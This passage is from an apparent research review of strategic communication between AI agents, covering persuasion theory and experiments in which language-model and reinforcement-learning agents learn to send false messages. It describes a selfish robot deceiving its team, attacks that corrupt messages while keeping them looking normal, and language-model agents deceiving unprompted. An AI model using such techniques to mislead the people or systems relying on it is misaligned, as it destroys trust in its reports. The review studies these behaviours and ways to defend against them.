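In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as senders in this game. They gave each model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and the model wrote a short message. They collected 39,569 messages at five levels of bias, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. They then fitted a statistical receiver that estimated the state from each message, and scored informativeness from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals the state fully).

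| Bias b | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Informativeness of that equilibrium | Average informativeness of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

(The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.)

The models mostly announced the state plus their own bias, ω + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The fitted receiver subtracted the constant, so the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference. In 2024 Condorelli and Furlan simulated reinforcement learners in the same game. According to Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the learners' messages also tended to become less informative as the bias grew.

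Some of the models could produce the equilibrium messages when told how many intervals to use. The four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. But using intervals increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 cases, because the receiver had already learned to decode whatever the sender said. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these models would do if vague messages reduced the sender's loss.

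It also leaves out the credulous receiver, which takes the constant exaggeration ω + b at face value. Such a receiver would have supplied exactly what the sender wanted, but would have lost at most b², or 0.0144 at the largest bias. That is less than the 0.035 it would lose in the best two-message equilibrium, where the sender is strategically vague.

### What the sender's commitment changes

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender that can commit in advance to how it will disclose information. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order) and must report the result truthfully.

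With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also returns it for three in seven innocent ones:

P(guilty | "guilty") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

The judge is just willing to convict when the probability of guilt is 0.5, and so convicts the 60% of defendants for whom the investigation produces that result. The judge does this knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

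Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's possible beliefs average to the starting belief. Here they are 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which average to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this to solve the general problem. They plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the plot. The height of that curve at the starting belief μ is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve. For the prosecutor, the plot jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so the curve's height is 2μ up to that point, which gives 0.6 at μ = 0.3.

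The same calculation works for the two routes. Suppose a sender always knows whether A is clear and always wants the receiver to take B. It does best by committing to say "blocked" whenever A is blocked and two thirds of the time when A is clear. After hearing "blocked", the receiver puts the chance that A is clear at 0.4, which is just low enough for it to switch to B. The receiver therefore takes B five times in six. A sender that always says "blocked" gains nothing if the receiver knows it does so, so committing to tell the truth some of the time gains the sender a great deal.

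Commitment means that the prosecutor fixes the investigation before knowing the result, the judge sees which investigation it was, and the result reaches the judge unaltered. If the prosecutor could alter the result, they would always report "guilty", the judge would learn nothing, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to 0. With commitment, the receiver can interpret each message using the rule the sender committed to, whereas in cheap talk the receiver has to work out which messages the sender would want to send in each state.

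Kamenica and Gentzkow give several settings where this assumption is reasonable. US law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. A software agent might come close by running reporting code that the receiver can inspect and the sender cannot change. Merely announcing a rule is weaker, because the announcement is cheap talk unless the receiver can check it. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), for example, the persuading language model explains its information structure during the conversation, with no prior agreement.

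Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank that sometimes releases its official report and sometimes a message chosen by a political leader. A firm deciding how much to invest cannot tell which it has received. Suppose the prosecutor can also replace the investigation's result with "guilty", unnoticed, with probability q. If q is at most 3/7, the prosecutor can still get convictions 60% of the time by ordering a stricter investigation, which keeps the total share of innocent defendants reported as "guilty" at three in seven. If q is even slightly above 3/7, the conviction rate drops to zero, because "guilty" is too unreliable for the judge to convict even when the investigation is perfect.

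*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives conditions under which a sender that has evidence but cannot commit does as well as one that can commit. The prosecutor's result fails if there is even a small chance that the prosecutor has no investigation to show. The judge then has to acquit when shown nothing, so some guilty defendants go free and the conviction rate falls below 60%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating benefits the sender more than full commitment. No prosecutor could therefore get this judge to convict more than 60% of the time, provided the judge understands how the prosecutor reports. They also find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can make the sender communicate less, which does not happen in cheap talk.

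### Why a receiver that understands the sender does not lose

In the example, the prosecutor steers the judge without harming them. A judge who always acquitted would be right 70% of the time. Under the prosecutor's investigation, the judge acquits 40% of defendants, all of them innocent, and convicts 60%, half of them guilty, and is still right 70% of the time. The receiver choosing between two routes also averages 5 with or without the committed sender. In both cases, the sender gets all the benefit of the information.

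This holds generally. Let a₀ be the action the receiver would take without any message. After each message m, the receiver chooses the action a that is best under its updated belief, and a₀ is still available, so

E[u(a, s) | m] ≥ E[u(a₀, s) | m]

When we average over all messages, the right-hand side becomes what the receiver would get by ignoring them. The guarantee applies only to the average, and half the people this judge convicts are still innocent.

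The argument assumes that the receiver forms the right belief after each message, which requires the right model of the sender. Suppose the judge believes that investigations are perfect, but the prosecutor reports "guilty" every time. The judge then convicts everyone and is right 30% of the time, but would be right 70% of the time by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone. Receivers who know what the sender stands to gain can still trust messages too much, a tendency that *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls "credulity".

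*Causal Persuasion* (2026) contrasts two receivers facing a sender that proposes a causal model. The credulous receiver acts as if the proposed model were true, while the sceptical receiver acts only if every model consistent with the evidence supports acting. This scepticism protects the receiver but makes it reject good advice whenever a far-fetched model fits the evidence and does not support acting.

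The sender in the courtroom also has the advantage of moving first. If the judge could commit first to convicting only when guilt is certain, the prosecutor's best reply would be a perfect investigation. The conviction rate would drop to 30%, and every verdict would be right. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that the sender's power comes partly from moving first, not only from private information. Its experiments covered 87 settings, 62 of which had known theoretical solutions. Of five language models tested, only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 matched those solutions well enough to be kept. With these two, long-running persuasion produced results consistent with long-running bargaining, as the paper's argument predicts. Because the experimenters selected the models for agreeing with theory, the result is weak evidence about agents in general.

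### Receivers that update their beliefs wrongly

A receiver can also understand the sender's rule perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from a message. People often give too little weight to advice from algorithms, and Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model this with a single number α. If Bayes' rule would move the belief from μ to ν, the receiver moves only part of the way:

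distorted belief = (1 − α)μ + αν

The receiver follows Bayes' rule when α = 1 and ignores the message when α = 0. Between these values it under-reacts, so its distorted belief lies between its old belief and the correct new one. Persuasion provably never leaves such a receiver worse off than no message at all. If the old belief favours the default action and the distorted belief favours another, the correct belief must favour that other action too, so the receiver leaves its default only when the evidence justifies it.

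Under-reaction can even benefit the receiver. To win a conviction from a judge with α below 1, the prosecutor has to supply evidence that would raise a Bayesian judge's belief to 0.3 + 0.2/α. Applying the formula to the courtroom gives these results:

| Weight α on the evidence | Correct belief needed to get a conviction | Conviction rate | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | out of reach | 0% | 70% |
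| 0.3 | 0.97 | 31% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 43% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 75% | 55% |

The last row lies outside the range that Pan and colleagues study. A judge with α = 2 shifts their belief twice as far as the evidence warrants, so they hold a belief of 0.5 when the correct one is 0.4. This judge is right only 55% of the time and would do better to ignore the prosecutor. The guarantee for receivers that trust too little therefore does not extend to receivers that trust too much.

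A receiver's benefit from being hard to persuade depends on the sender adjusting to it. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, with α = 0.2, a sender that wrongly assumes the receiver follows Bayes' rule offers evidence too weak to persuade it, and the receiver earns 0. A sender that knows α has to offer stronger evidence, and the receiver earns 1/3. With α = 1/3, however, the receiver earns 0.30 from the mistaken sender and only 0.25 from the informed one.

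A sender can learn α quickly from the receiver's actions. In courtroom terms, a prosecutor loses a few convictions by presenting somewhat stronger evidence than necessary, whereas slightly too weak evidence wins none. Pan and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with strong evidence and weakens it in steps. When the judge acquits, the algorithm returns to the last level that worked and continues with a much smaller step size, the square of the previous one. Over T rounds, the total shortfall compared with knowing α from the start grows only as log log T, and no algorithm can improve on this rate. Going from a thousand rounds to a million increases log log T by less than 40%.

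A sender might also practise in advance on simulated receivers. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, to play receivers with specified distortions. In the opening round of one worked example, the trained model followed its assigned updating rule more closely than the base model did. If such models prove to imitate real receivers accurately, a sender could do much of its probing on the models.

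### Evidence and penalties

Several mechanisms give a sender that would otherwise distort its reports a reason to be honest. A simple one is to let the sender attach evidence it cannot fake. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Grossman and Milgrom started this line of work in 1981 with models in which a sender may withhold information but not lie.

Suppose the robot can show a tamper-proof battery reading and always wants as much charge as possible. A robot with the greatest need shows its reading. If the rest stayed silent, the station would supply their average need, about 0.5, so every robot that needs more than this would also show its reading. The average need of the silent robots then drops to 0.25, and so on, until only robots with zero need stay silent.

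This stops working if robots sometimes have no reading to show. Let q be the chance of that. Silence is then no longer proof of a low need, and the lowest needs can hide behind the missing readings. The robots that hide are those whose need is below t, where t is also the amount the station supplies after silence. Solving for t gives

t = √q / (1 + √q)

If 1% of readings are missing, the lowest 9% of needs stay hidden, and if 10% are missing, the lowest 24% do. The argument also assumes that the receiver is suspicious of silence, which many receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment were not.

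Verification also doesn't stop the sender from choosing how to produce the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor may hide its result but not falsify it, the possible outcomes are the same as with full commitment. The prosecutor still wins 60% of cases without making a false statement. To prevent this, someone else would have to choose the investigation.

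A penalty can discourage lying. Suppose the charging robot incurs a penalty of λ(r − ω)² for reporting r when it needs ω, so bigger lies are penalised more. If the station knows how much the robot pads its reports and subtracts that amount, the padding settles at b/λ. With b = 1/20 and λ = 1, every robot adds 0.05 and the station learns the exact need. With λ = 0.1, every robot would add 0.5, but reports cannot exceed 1, so robots with large needs all send the same top report. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) shows in a related model that, as the penalty for misreporting becomes small, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk.

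Penalties usually depend on someone checking, and checking costs something. In a version of the two-route example, the sender sees perfectly and wants A for itself. It gains G if it lies successfully and pays a fine F if the receiver discovers the lie. The receiver can send a drone to look at A for 0.5. If the sender were always honest, the receiver would never check, and the sender would then start lying. In equilibrium, the sender lies in 1 out of 11 cases where A is clear, which is just enough to make a check worth its cost. The receiver checks a fraction G/(G + F) of the "blocked" reports.

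Raising the fine therefore makes the receiver check less, and the sender lies as often as before. The receiver averages 6.73, compared with 7 from a completely honest sender. The receiver can do better by committing in advance to check slightly more often than G/(G + F), because the sender then loses on average by lying. With a fine nine times the gain, checking just over one "blocked" report in ten is enough, and the receiver averages about 6.97.

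### Reputation and payments for truth

In repeated play, the penalty can come from the receiver itself, which stops listening to a sender that it has caught lying. Let H be what the sender gains per round from being believed, d the chance that the receiver discovers a lie, and δ the weight the sender gives to each round relative to the one before it. A lie that gains G is not worthwhile if

G ≤ d × H × δ / (1 − δ)

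If G = 6, H = 1 and the receiver discovers half of all lies, δ must be at least 12/13, or about 0.92. If it discovers only one in ten, δ must be above 0.98.

A receiver that takes B after every "blocked" report never sees A, so d is zero unless somebody else passes by. Reputation also fails when the sender can return under a new identity, or when both sides know which round is the last. In the last round, the sender has nothing to lose by lying. A receiver that expects this will ignore the last report whatever the sender did before, so the threat of being ignored does not deter lying in the previous round. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

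The receiver can also compare the sender's reports with how often blockages normally occur. If A is blocked half the time and a sender reports "blocked" in 90 rounds out of 100, the receiver can tell that it is lying without checking any individual report. But a sender that reports "blocked" in about half the rounds can still say "clear" when A is blocked and save its "blocked" reports for rounds when it wants A to itself.

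A receiver can also pay the sender for accuracy by using a scoring rule, which bases the payment on the probability the sender reported and what then happened. Suppose the sender reports a probability r that A is clear and receives M × [1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 if A is clear and 0 otherwise. If the sender's real estimate is p, reporting r instead lowers its expected payment by M(r − p)², so its best report is p.

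A sender that puts the chance at 0.9 has to report less than 0.4 to make a trusting receiver switch to B. This costs the sender at least 0.25M, so it does better by being honest if M is more than four times what it gains from having A to itself. But if its estimate is 0.42, reporting 0.39 costs only 0.0009M and is probably worth it. The receiver loses little from such a small shift, so the rule is weakest where lies do the least harm. A more serious problem is that if nobody looks at A, there is no x to calculate the payment from.

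Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with a second sender's report. Suppose two vehicles pass A, each judges it correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A scheme gives each a reward of 1 if their reports agree. If the other vehicle is honest, an honest report agrees with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and a reversed one with probability 0.18, so an honest report earns more on average.

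Both vehicles can earn the full reward of 1 every time by always saying "blocked". The scheme also discourages honest reports of rare events. If A is blocked only one time in twenty, a vehicle that sees a blockage should expect the other to report one with probability only 0.36, so it earns more by saying "clear".

Subtracting 1 whenever a vehicle's report on A matches the other's report on an unrelated road with the same rate of blockages fixes both problems. Two vehicles that always say "blocked" then earn 1 − 1 = 0, while honest ones average 0.32 if roads are blocked half the time and 0.06 if they are blocked one time in twenty. This does not stop two vehicles from agreeing to swap "clear" and "blocked", because swapped reports match as often as honest ones. It also fails if one cause, such as a misleading road sign, fools both vehicles in the same way. The payments must also outweigh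 whatever the senders gain by having A to themselves.

### Competing senders

Rivalry between senders can also bring out the truth. Suppose a defence lawyer can order further tests after the prosecutor's investigation. If the investigation leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0.5, just enough to convict, the defence can order a test that identifies a small fraction of the guilty with certainty and gives no result for anyone else. The judge's belief about the remaining defendants then drops below 0.5, and they go free. The prosecutor's best response is to leave the defence no ambiguity to exploit. Huynh (2026) notes in *Robust Is Salient* that earlier theory found that rival senders in a zero-sum contest reveal everything under most preferences.

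Competition between senders helps the receiver only if the senders can produce evidence or commit to their tests. If they can use only cheap talk, a sender that wants the receiver to take route B always says route A is "blocked", its rival always says it is "clear", and the receiver learns nothing. Competition also does not help if both senders want the receiver to make the same mistake.

Huynh studies what a truthful sender should say when its channel is too narrow to reveal everything and a rival can argue against it. In the task, which comes from a party game, a speaker must point a listener to one hidden pair out of 100 by choosing a single option from a short menu. The rival knows the answer, sees the speaker's choice and argues for whichever wrong pair that choice leaves most plausible. With no rival, the best option is the one that makes the right pair most probable. As the rival becomes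 more persuasive, the best option shifts to the one that gives the right pair the largest lead over its strongest competitor.

A sufficiently persuasive rival changed which option was best in 18.2% of 200,000 generated items. In those items, switching to the more robust option gave up an average of 28% of the range between the menu's best and worst probabilities for the right pair. The absolute loss was only about a third of a percentage point, because the listener was choosing among 100 pairs and no option made the right one very likely.

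Huynh then gave 108 of the items to seven language models, with and without a description of the rival. Including it changed the choice on 30 to 77 items, depending on the model. But on all 108, the best option against the rival was also the one that best described the right pair. A model that anticipated the rival would have made the same choice as one that only picked the closest description, so the experiment cannot show whether any model took the rival's argument into account.

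## How trained agents learn to mislead and how much harm they do

The senders in the theory know the game and calculate their best reports, whereas a trained agent has to find its reports by trial and error, guided only by a reward. Experiments since 2020 show that such agents can learn to send false messages without being asked to. The receivers have lost anywhere from almost none of their reward to more than two thirds of it.

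### One self-interested robot in a cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated robots on three grid tasks. In coverage, six robots explore a map of 24 × 24 cells, and a robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters a cell that no robot has visited. Split coverage is similar, but the robots start in the left half of the map, only cells in the right half count, and a single gap connects the two. In path planning, sixteen robots share a small warehouse where no two can occupy the same cell, and each earns 1 for every step it spends at its own goal. Each robot sees only the cells around it, condenses what it sees into a list of numbers, and sends the list to any robot within range.

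The whole team first learned to maximise its total reward. The experimenters then replaced one robot with a self-interested one, which learned to maximise only its own reward while the other robots' policies stayed fixed. Finally, they let the other robots resume training alongside it.

The self-interested robot learned by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the parameters of a network so that actions followed by better results than expected become more likely. For this robot, agent n, the direction of each adjustment is

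gⁿ = E[ Aⁿ(s) × Σⱼ ∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) ]

The advantage, Aⁿ(s), is how much better agent n did than expected from state s. πʲ(aʲ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aʲ when the agents' observations are z, and ∇ gives the change in agent n's parameters that would raise this probability fastest. The sum includes every agent's action, not only agent n's as in ordinary training, because agent n's messages feed into the other agents' networks and so its parameters influence what they do.

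If a teammate turns away from an unexplored corridor and agent n then collects more cells than expected, the update makes agent n more likely to send messages that turn teammates away in such situations. The formula includes neither the truth of the message nor the teammate's loss.

The messages are lists of numbers, so to find out whether they were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct a cooperative robot's observation from its message. They then applied this decoder to the self-interested robot's messages. It recovered what the cooperative robots had seen, but the self-interested robot's messages decoded to a false map of where that robot had been or, in path planning, to a false goal.

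A bad reconstruction would not by itself prove that the robot was lying, since it might have learned a different code. But its teammates' networks had not changed and still interpreted every message by the old code. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a second decoder on each robot's combined incoming messages, and it showed that the teammates' information about the covered area was also wrong.

The table gives the average reward per robot:

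| Task | Who | Cooperative team, no messages | Cooperative team with messages | One self-interested robot | Same, but it cannot send messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 63.2 | 67.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| | Self-interested robot | – | – | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team | 38.9 | 52.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| | Self-interested robot | – | – | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
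| Path planning | Team | 22.4 | 29.1 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| | Self-interested robot | – | – | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

The self-interested robot's advantage came entirely from its messages. Without them, it earned less than its teammates in every task, and with them it earned at least twice as much as they did. A team with one liar also did worse than a team that had never had messages, although in split coverage the gap is small compared with the variation between episodes. This fits Hu and colleagues' distinction between a lost message, which only withholds information, and a manipulated one, which misleads.

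Multiplying the averages by the number of robots shows where the liar's gain came from. In coverage, all six robots together earned 332 with the lies and 339 when the liar could not send messages. In split coverage, they earned 265 either way. In these two tasks, the lies mostly transferred reward from the other robots to the liar. In path planning, the total fell from 438 to 171 with the lies. The liar gained about 20, while the other fifteen robots lost about 287. The coverage tasks have a limited number of unvisited cells, so another robot usually collects what one robot misses. In path planning, each robot is rewarded for sitting at its own goal, so when a lie keeps a robot away from its goal, no other robot gets that reward.

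Retraining restored the team to between 91% and 96% of its original reward, about the same as when the liar could not send messages. In split coverage and path planning, the retrained team also did better than a team without messages, so the robots had evidently not stopped listening to each other. The liar earned less than when it could not send messages. The team may have learned to use the false messages as information, as an alert receiver does when it reverses a hostile sender's reports, or it may have just learned to compete harder.

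At this stage only the team was learning, while the liar kept the policy it had learned against the old team. A liar with a fixed policy is the easiest kind to counter. The experiment therefore shows that a team can recover from a particular liar after training against it. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where the liar also keeps learning for future work.

### When lying does and does not appear

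In the coverage task, the self-interested robot learned to lie when it was in the same half of the map as the team, but not when they had nothing to compete for. To remove the competition, Blumenkamp and Prorok put the robot alone in the left half and the team in the right half, while still letting them exchange messages. The team kept covering the same area as before, and cutting off the self-interested robot's messages made no difference to either side.

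The gradient formula explains this. If the teammates' actions have no effect on agent n's reward, their terms in the sum average out to zero, and training does not favour one message over another. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that lying emerges when agents draw their rewards from a finite pool or compete for resources. Their self-interested robot ignored what happened to the others, but it was not designed to be hostile.

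A lie also needs receivers who already attach a meaning to the message. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave bargaining agents two channels, one whose messages had a built-in meaning and one whose messages started out with none. Self-interested agents could negotiate fairly over the first channel but never learned to use the second effectively. Agents rewarded for each other's gains as well as their own did learn to use it. Blumenkamp and Prorok's lying agent avoided this obstacle because the team had learned its code while every agent still cooperated and could not change it afterwards.

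*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) later showed that standard learning algorithms can produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflict, and that these agents communicate more the more their interests agree. Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk predicts this pattern. A self-interested sender that trains from scratch alongside self-interested receivers is therefore more likely to develop messages that nobody uses than successful lies. The risk of deception is greater when a selfish agent joins a team that already has a working language.

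Competition seems to predict lying less well in language models, which already know a language when they start interacting. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (2026), put agents running on GPT-5.4 in a simulation where they gathered resources and could write to each other freely. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. Agents whose goals were fully aligned deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents. Competition over resources may explain how a reward teaches an agent to lie, but models that have already learned from human text can deceive without it.

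Deceiving more often does not necessarily make an agent more successful. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models deceived by default. Explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's messages from 0.64 to 0.78, but did not improve win rates.

### Senders trained to do harm

Most later experiments with trained teams use a hostile sender, and usually penalise it for straying far from normal messages. In the 2022 attack by Xue and colleagues, the compromised agent learns to maximise

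−(expected team reward) − α × (average squared difference between the normal and altered messages)

The constant α determines how much harm the sender gives up to keep its messages looking normal. The sender only needs to see how the team's reward changes, whereas Blumenkamp and Prorok's gradient required access to the receivers' networks.

Xue and colleagues tested this on three teams, each with a different way of communicating. In a game where three predators had to cooperate to catch prey, the sender's messages were effectively random noise at the start of its training and did no visible damage. By the end of training, they reduced the team's reward by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in the other. In an easy traffic task, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. In a harder one, it fell from 94.9% to 88.8%, a drop within the margin of error.

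These figures are hard to compare with others for two reasons. In the predator game, the experimenters stopped training the sender once the team's reward fell to a preset level, so 40% and 33% are not the most damage it could have done. The penalty also did not always keep the messages close to normal. In an example from the third team, which played the combat game StarCraft II, the altered messages were quite different from the originals.

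The selfish robot did comparable damage, though harming its teammates was not its objective. It reduced their average reward by 32% in coverage, 34% in split coverage and 69% in path planning. The tasks and teams differ too much for a ranking of the damage.

Wu, Ye and colleagues, in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (2023), studied counterfeit messages from an interceptor with even less information. It could not experiment on the team or see the team's rewards, and learned only from recordings of what the robots had observed, sent and done. The interceptor's objective was again both to make the team do badly and to alter as few bits of the team's messages as possible.

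For each bit altered, the counterfeits reduced the simulated robots' contacts with their targets by 2.3 to 4.8 times as much as random changes did. The difference was largest in a task where the robots chased a moving target that they could see at close range. Random changes had almost no effect there, however many bits were altered, because the robots could rely on their own sensors. But the counterfeits steered robots away from the target even when it was in view.

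The results also held on small physical robots. In one task, a speaker knew which of three coloured goals was correct and a listener had to drive to it. The listener averaged 0.34 contacts with the goal under random changes and none under the counterfeits. Wu and colleagues summarise the physical trials as a 201% reduction in reward, but this compares the counterfeits with random changes, not with an undisturbed team. Each figure is an average over only three episodes.

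The counterfeit messages kept most of their effect after the team trained for another 10,000 episodes without practising against them. The team of agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's study recovered because it trained with the lying agent present. These results suggest that further training gives a team little protection unless it includes the false messages.

Random messages can sometimes do about as much harm as learned ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, tested a communication method called T2MAC on four tasks and found that random messages did between 87% and 105% as much damage as learned ones. In StarCraft II, for example, the team's win rate fell from 81.2% to 27.8% under a learned attack and to 32.1% under random messages. These results probably differ from those of the earlier studies because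 the messages could change more. Ma and colleagues' random messages could take any valid value, whereas Xue and colleagues penalised large changes and Wu and colleagues limited the number of altered bits. A sender that can make only small changes has to choose them well, but one that can replace whole messages may do nearly as much harm with random content.

T2MAC may also have been unusually fragile, because 30% of its channels carried nearly 70% of the communication. Ma and colleagues retrained the team while a second program learned to cut its most important channels. This spread the traffic more evenly and raised the StarCraft win rate under the learned attack to 60.4%. Some of that improvement may come from practice at playing without messages.

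### Changing an action without doing harm

Standen and colleagues measured an attack's success as the share of targeted actions that changed, and scored its impact on the team separately. Their 2026 experiments assume an attacker that knows everything about the team and alters some of the messages reaching one agent at a time.

The two scores came apart most clearly in a traffic task with up to 20 cars and four junctions. Each car can only stop or go. These are the results when the attacks struck in about half of the time steps:

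| How the attack chose its moments | Targeted actions that changed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 |
| Sensitivity to messages that favour the action the receiver rates worst | 99% | 18.03 |
| Largest gap between the values of the best and worst actions | 96% | 15.23 |
| Highest value of the best action | 100% | 2.83 |
| Highest ratio of the best value to the worst | 100% | 0.16 |

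The attack in the last row changed every action it targeted and had almost no effect on safety. Each car has only two actions, so changing one always produces the other, and the attacks must differ in which cars they affected and when. The scoring deducts 0.01 for each step a car spends on the road and 10 for a collision. Stopping at an empty junction loses a little time, but driving out in front of another car causes a crash. The most harmful attacks changed the receiver's action when it had a strong reason to prefer the other one.

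Another comparison supports this reading. The team's reward fell from −28 to about −32 when the attacker tried only to move the receiver off its preferred action, and to −218 when the attacker aimed for the action the receiver rated worst. In a two-action task these aims are the same, but in Standen and colleagues' method the aim also determines which moments count as vulnerable. A receiver is easiest to move off its preferred action when it rates both actions almost equally, and switching then lowers the reward only slightly, as in the two-route example.

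A study that reports only how often messages changed an agent's behaviour can greatly overstate the danger. It can also understate it, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still be serious if it succeeds at a critical moment.

### Shared observations and short messages

Standen and colleagues ran the same attacks on two kinds of communication. In one, agents sent each other their full observations. In the other, called Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), they learned to send one of four short messages, each a pair of numbers equal to 1 or −1. The table compares each undisturbed team with its worst result under any of the attacks in the main comparison:

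| Task and measure | Full observations, no attack | Full observations, worst result | Short messages, no attack | Short messages, worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: agents at the goal, out of 3 | 2.70 | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| Predator–prey, four directions: prey caught, out of 6 | 4.68 | 4.02 | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Predator–prey with diagonal moves: prey caught, out of 6 | 3.96 | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.98 |
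| Traffic, one junction: collisions | 0.01 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Traffic, four junctions: collisions | 0.14 | 22.0 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Under attack, the team with short messages did much better in every task except navigation, where both teams' performance fell somewhat. Surprisingly, without an attack, the team with short messages was clearly worse only in navigation.

But the test favoured short messages. The attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1, while valid short messages are at least 2 apart, so it could distort a short message but never turn it into another valid one. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver could remove small changes by rounding each message to the nearest valid one. The attacker would then have to replace the whole message, which is what a lying sender does when it picks the wrong one of the four messages. The results therefore show that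 short messages resist distortion, but give little evidence about whether they resist lies.

Some messages also matter more to a receiver than others. Standen and colleagues ranked messages by how strongly each affected the receiver's choice, then altered the highest-ranked ones. This did at least as much harm as altering randomly chosen messages in 29 of 30 scenarios, though many were effectively ties. The choice of message mattered far less than the choice of which decision to disturb. In the diagonal predator–prey task, where the undisturbed team earned 35.6, their strongest attack reduced this to 17.1 with ranked messages and 20.8 with random ones. In the large traffic task, ranking made no clear difference.

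Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied networks that share their intermediate results, and found that a false message indistinguishable from a real one could severely degrade performance. The attack became weaker as the number of honest agents grew. This fits with Ma and colleagues' finding about concentrated channels, since a false message is likely to do more harm when the receiver has little other information.

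### When interference helps the team

Some attacks made the team perform better. In the navigation task, the agents that shared full observations earned a reward of 1.56 without attacks. When attacks occurred in about a quarter of the time steps, none of the eight lowered the reward, and one raised it to 2.04. For the agents with short messages, one attack raised the reward from 0.68 to 1.38. More frequent attacks eventually reduced the reward in both cases, to lows of 0.48 and −0.01.

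False messages should not improve the results of a well-trained team. Standen and colleagues assume that each agent accurately estimates the value of every action and takes the best one. If so, forcing it to take a different action could not improve the result. They concede that their own evidence does not support this assumption. They attribute the improvement to the agents having settled into a local optimum, a way of behaving that was not the best available but that small adjustments in training could not improve. A false message could then lead an agent to take a better action than the one it had learned.

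This makes the measured harm harder to interpret. If the receiver's ratings are wrong, an attack that aims for its lowest-rated action may push it towards a good one. The attack's average impact then mixes real damage with accidental corrections, and a badly trained team can look robust. For example, the navigation team with short messages got only 1.85 of its 3 agents to the goal before any attack, so its gains under attack are better evidence of poor training than of safe messages.

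## Steering a receiver's beliefs over many steps

A sender that will meet the same receiver again has to consider how each report affects both the receiver's next action and its later beliefs. The sender may accept a worse result now if that makes the receiver easier to mislead later.

### The receiver's belief as part of the sender's state

Against a memoryless receiver, the sender's planning problem depends only on the true state. A receiver that carries a belief b from one step to the next can react differently to the same report at different times, so the sender has to keep track of b too. If it knows the receiver's updating rule and everything the receiver has seen, it can work out b exactly and plan over the pair (s, b):

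W(s, b) = max over r in B(s) of [ g(s, a) + E W(s′, b′) ]

Here a is the action that a receiver with belief b takes after hearing report r, g is the sender's gain at this step, and b′ is the receiver's belief afterwards. The second term accounts for how the receiver's new belief affects the sender's later gains.

Ornik and Topcu (2018) set out this construction in general form in *Deception in Optimal Control*. In their running example, robbers head for one of three banks while the police watch and try to guess which. The robbers are rewarded for reaching their target if the police have guessed wrong and penalised if the police have guessed right. The direct route reveals the target, so the robbers do better to set off towards another bank and turn late. To plan such a route exactly, the robbers need to know what the police currently believe, how they update that belief, and how they will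 act on it. Ornik and Topcu treat gaps in this knowledge as further uncertainty in the deceiver's planning problem.

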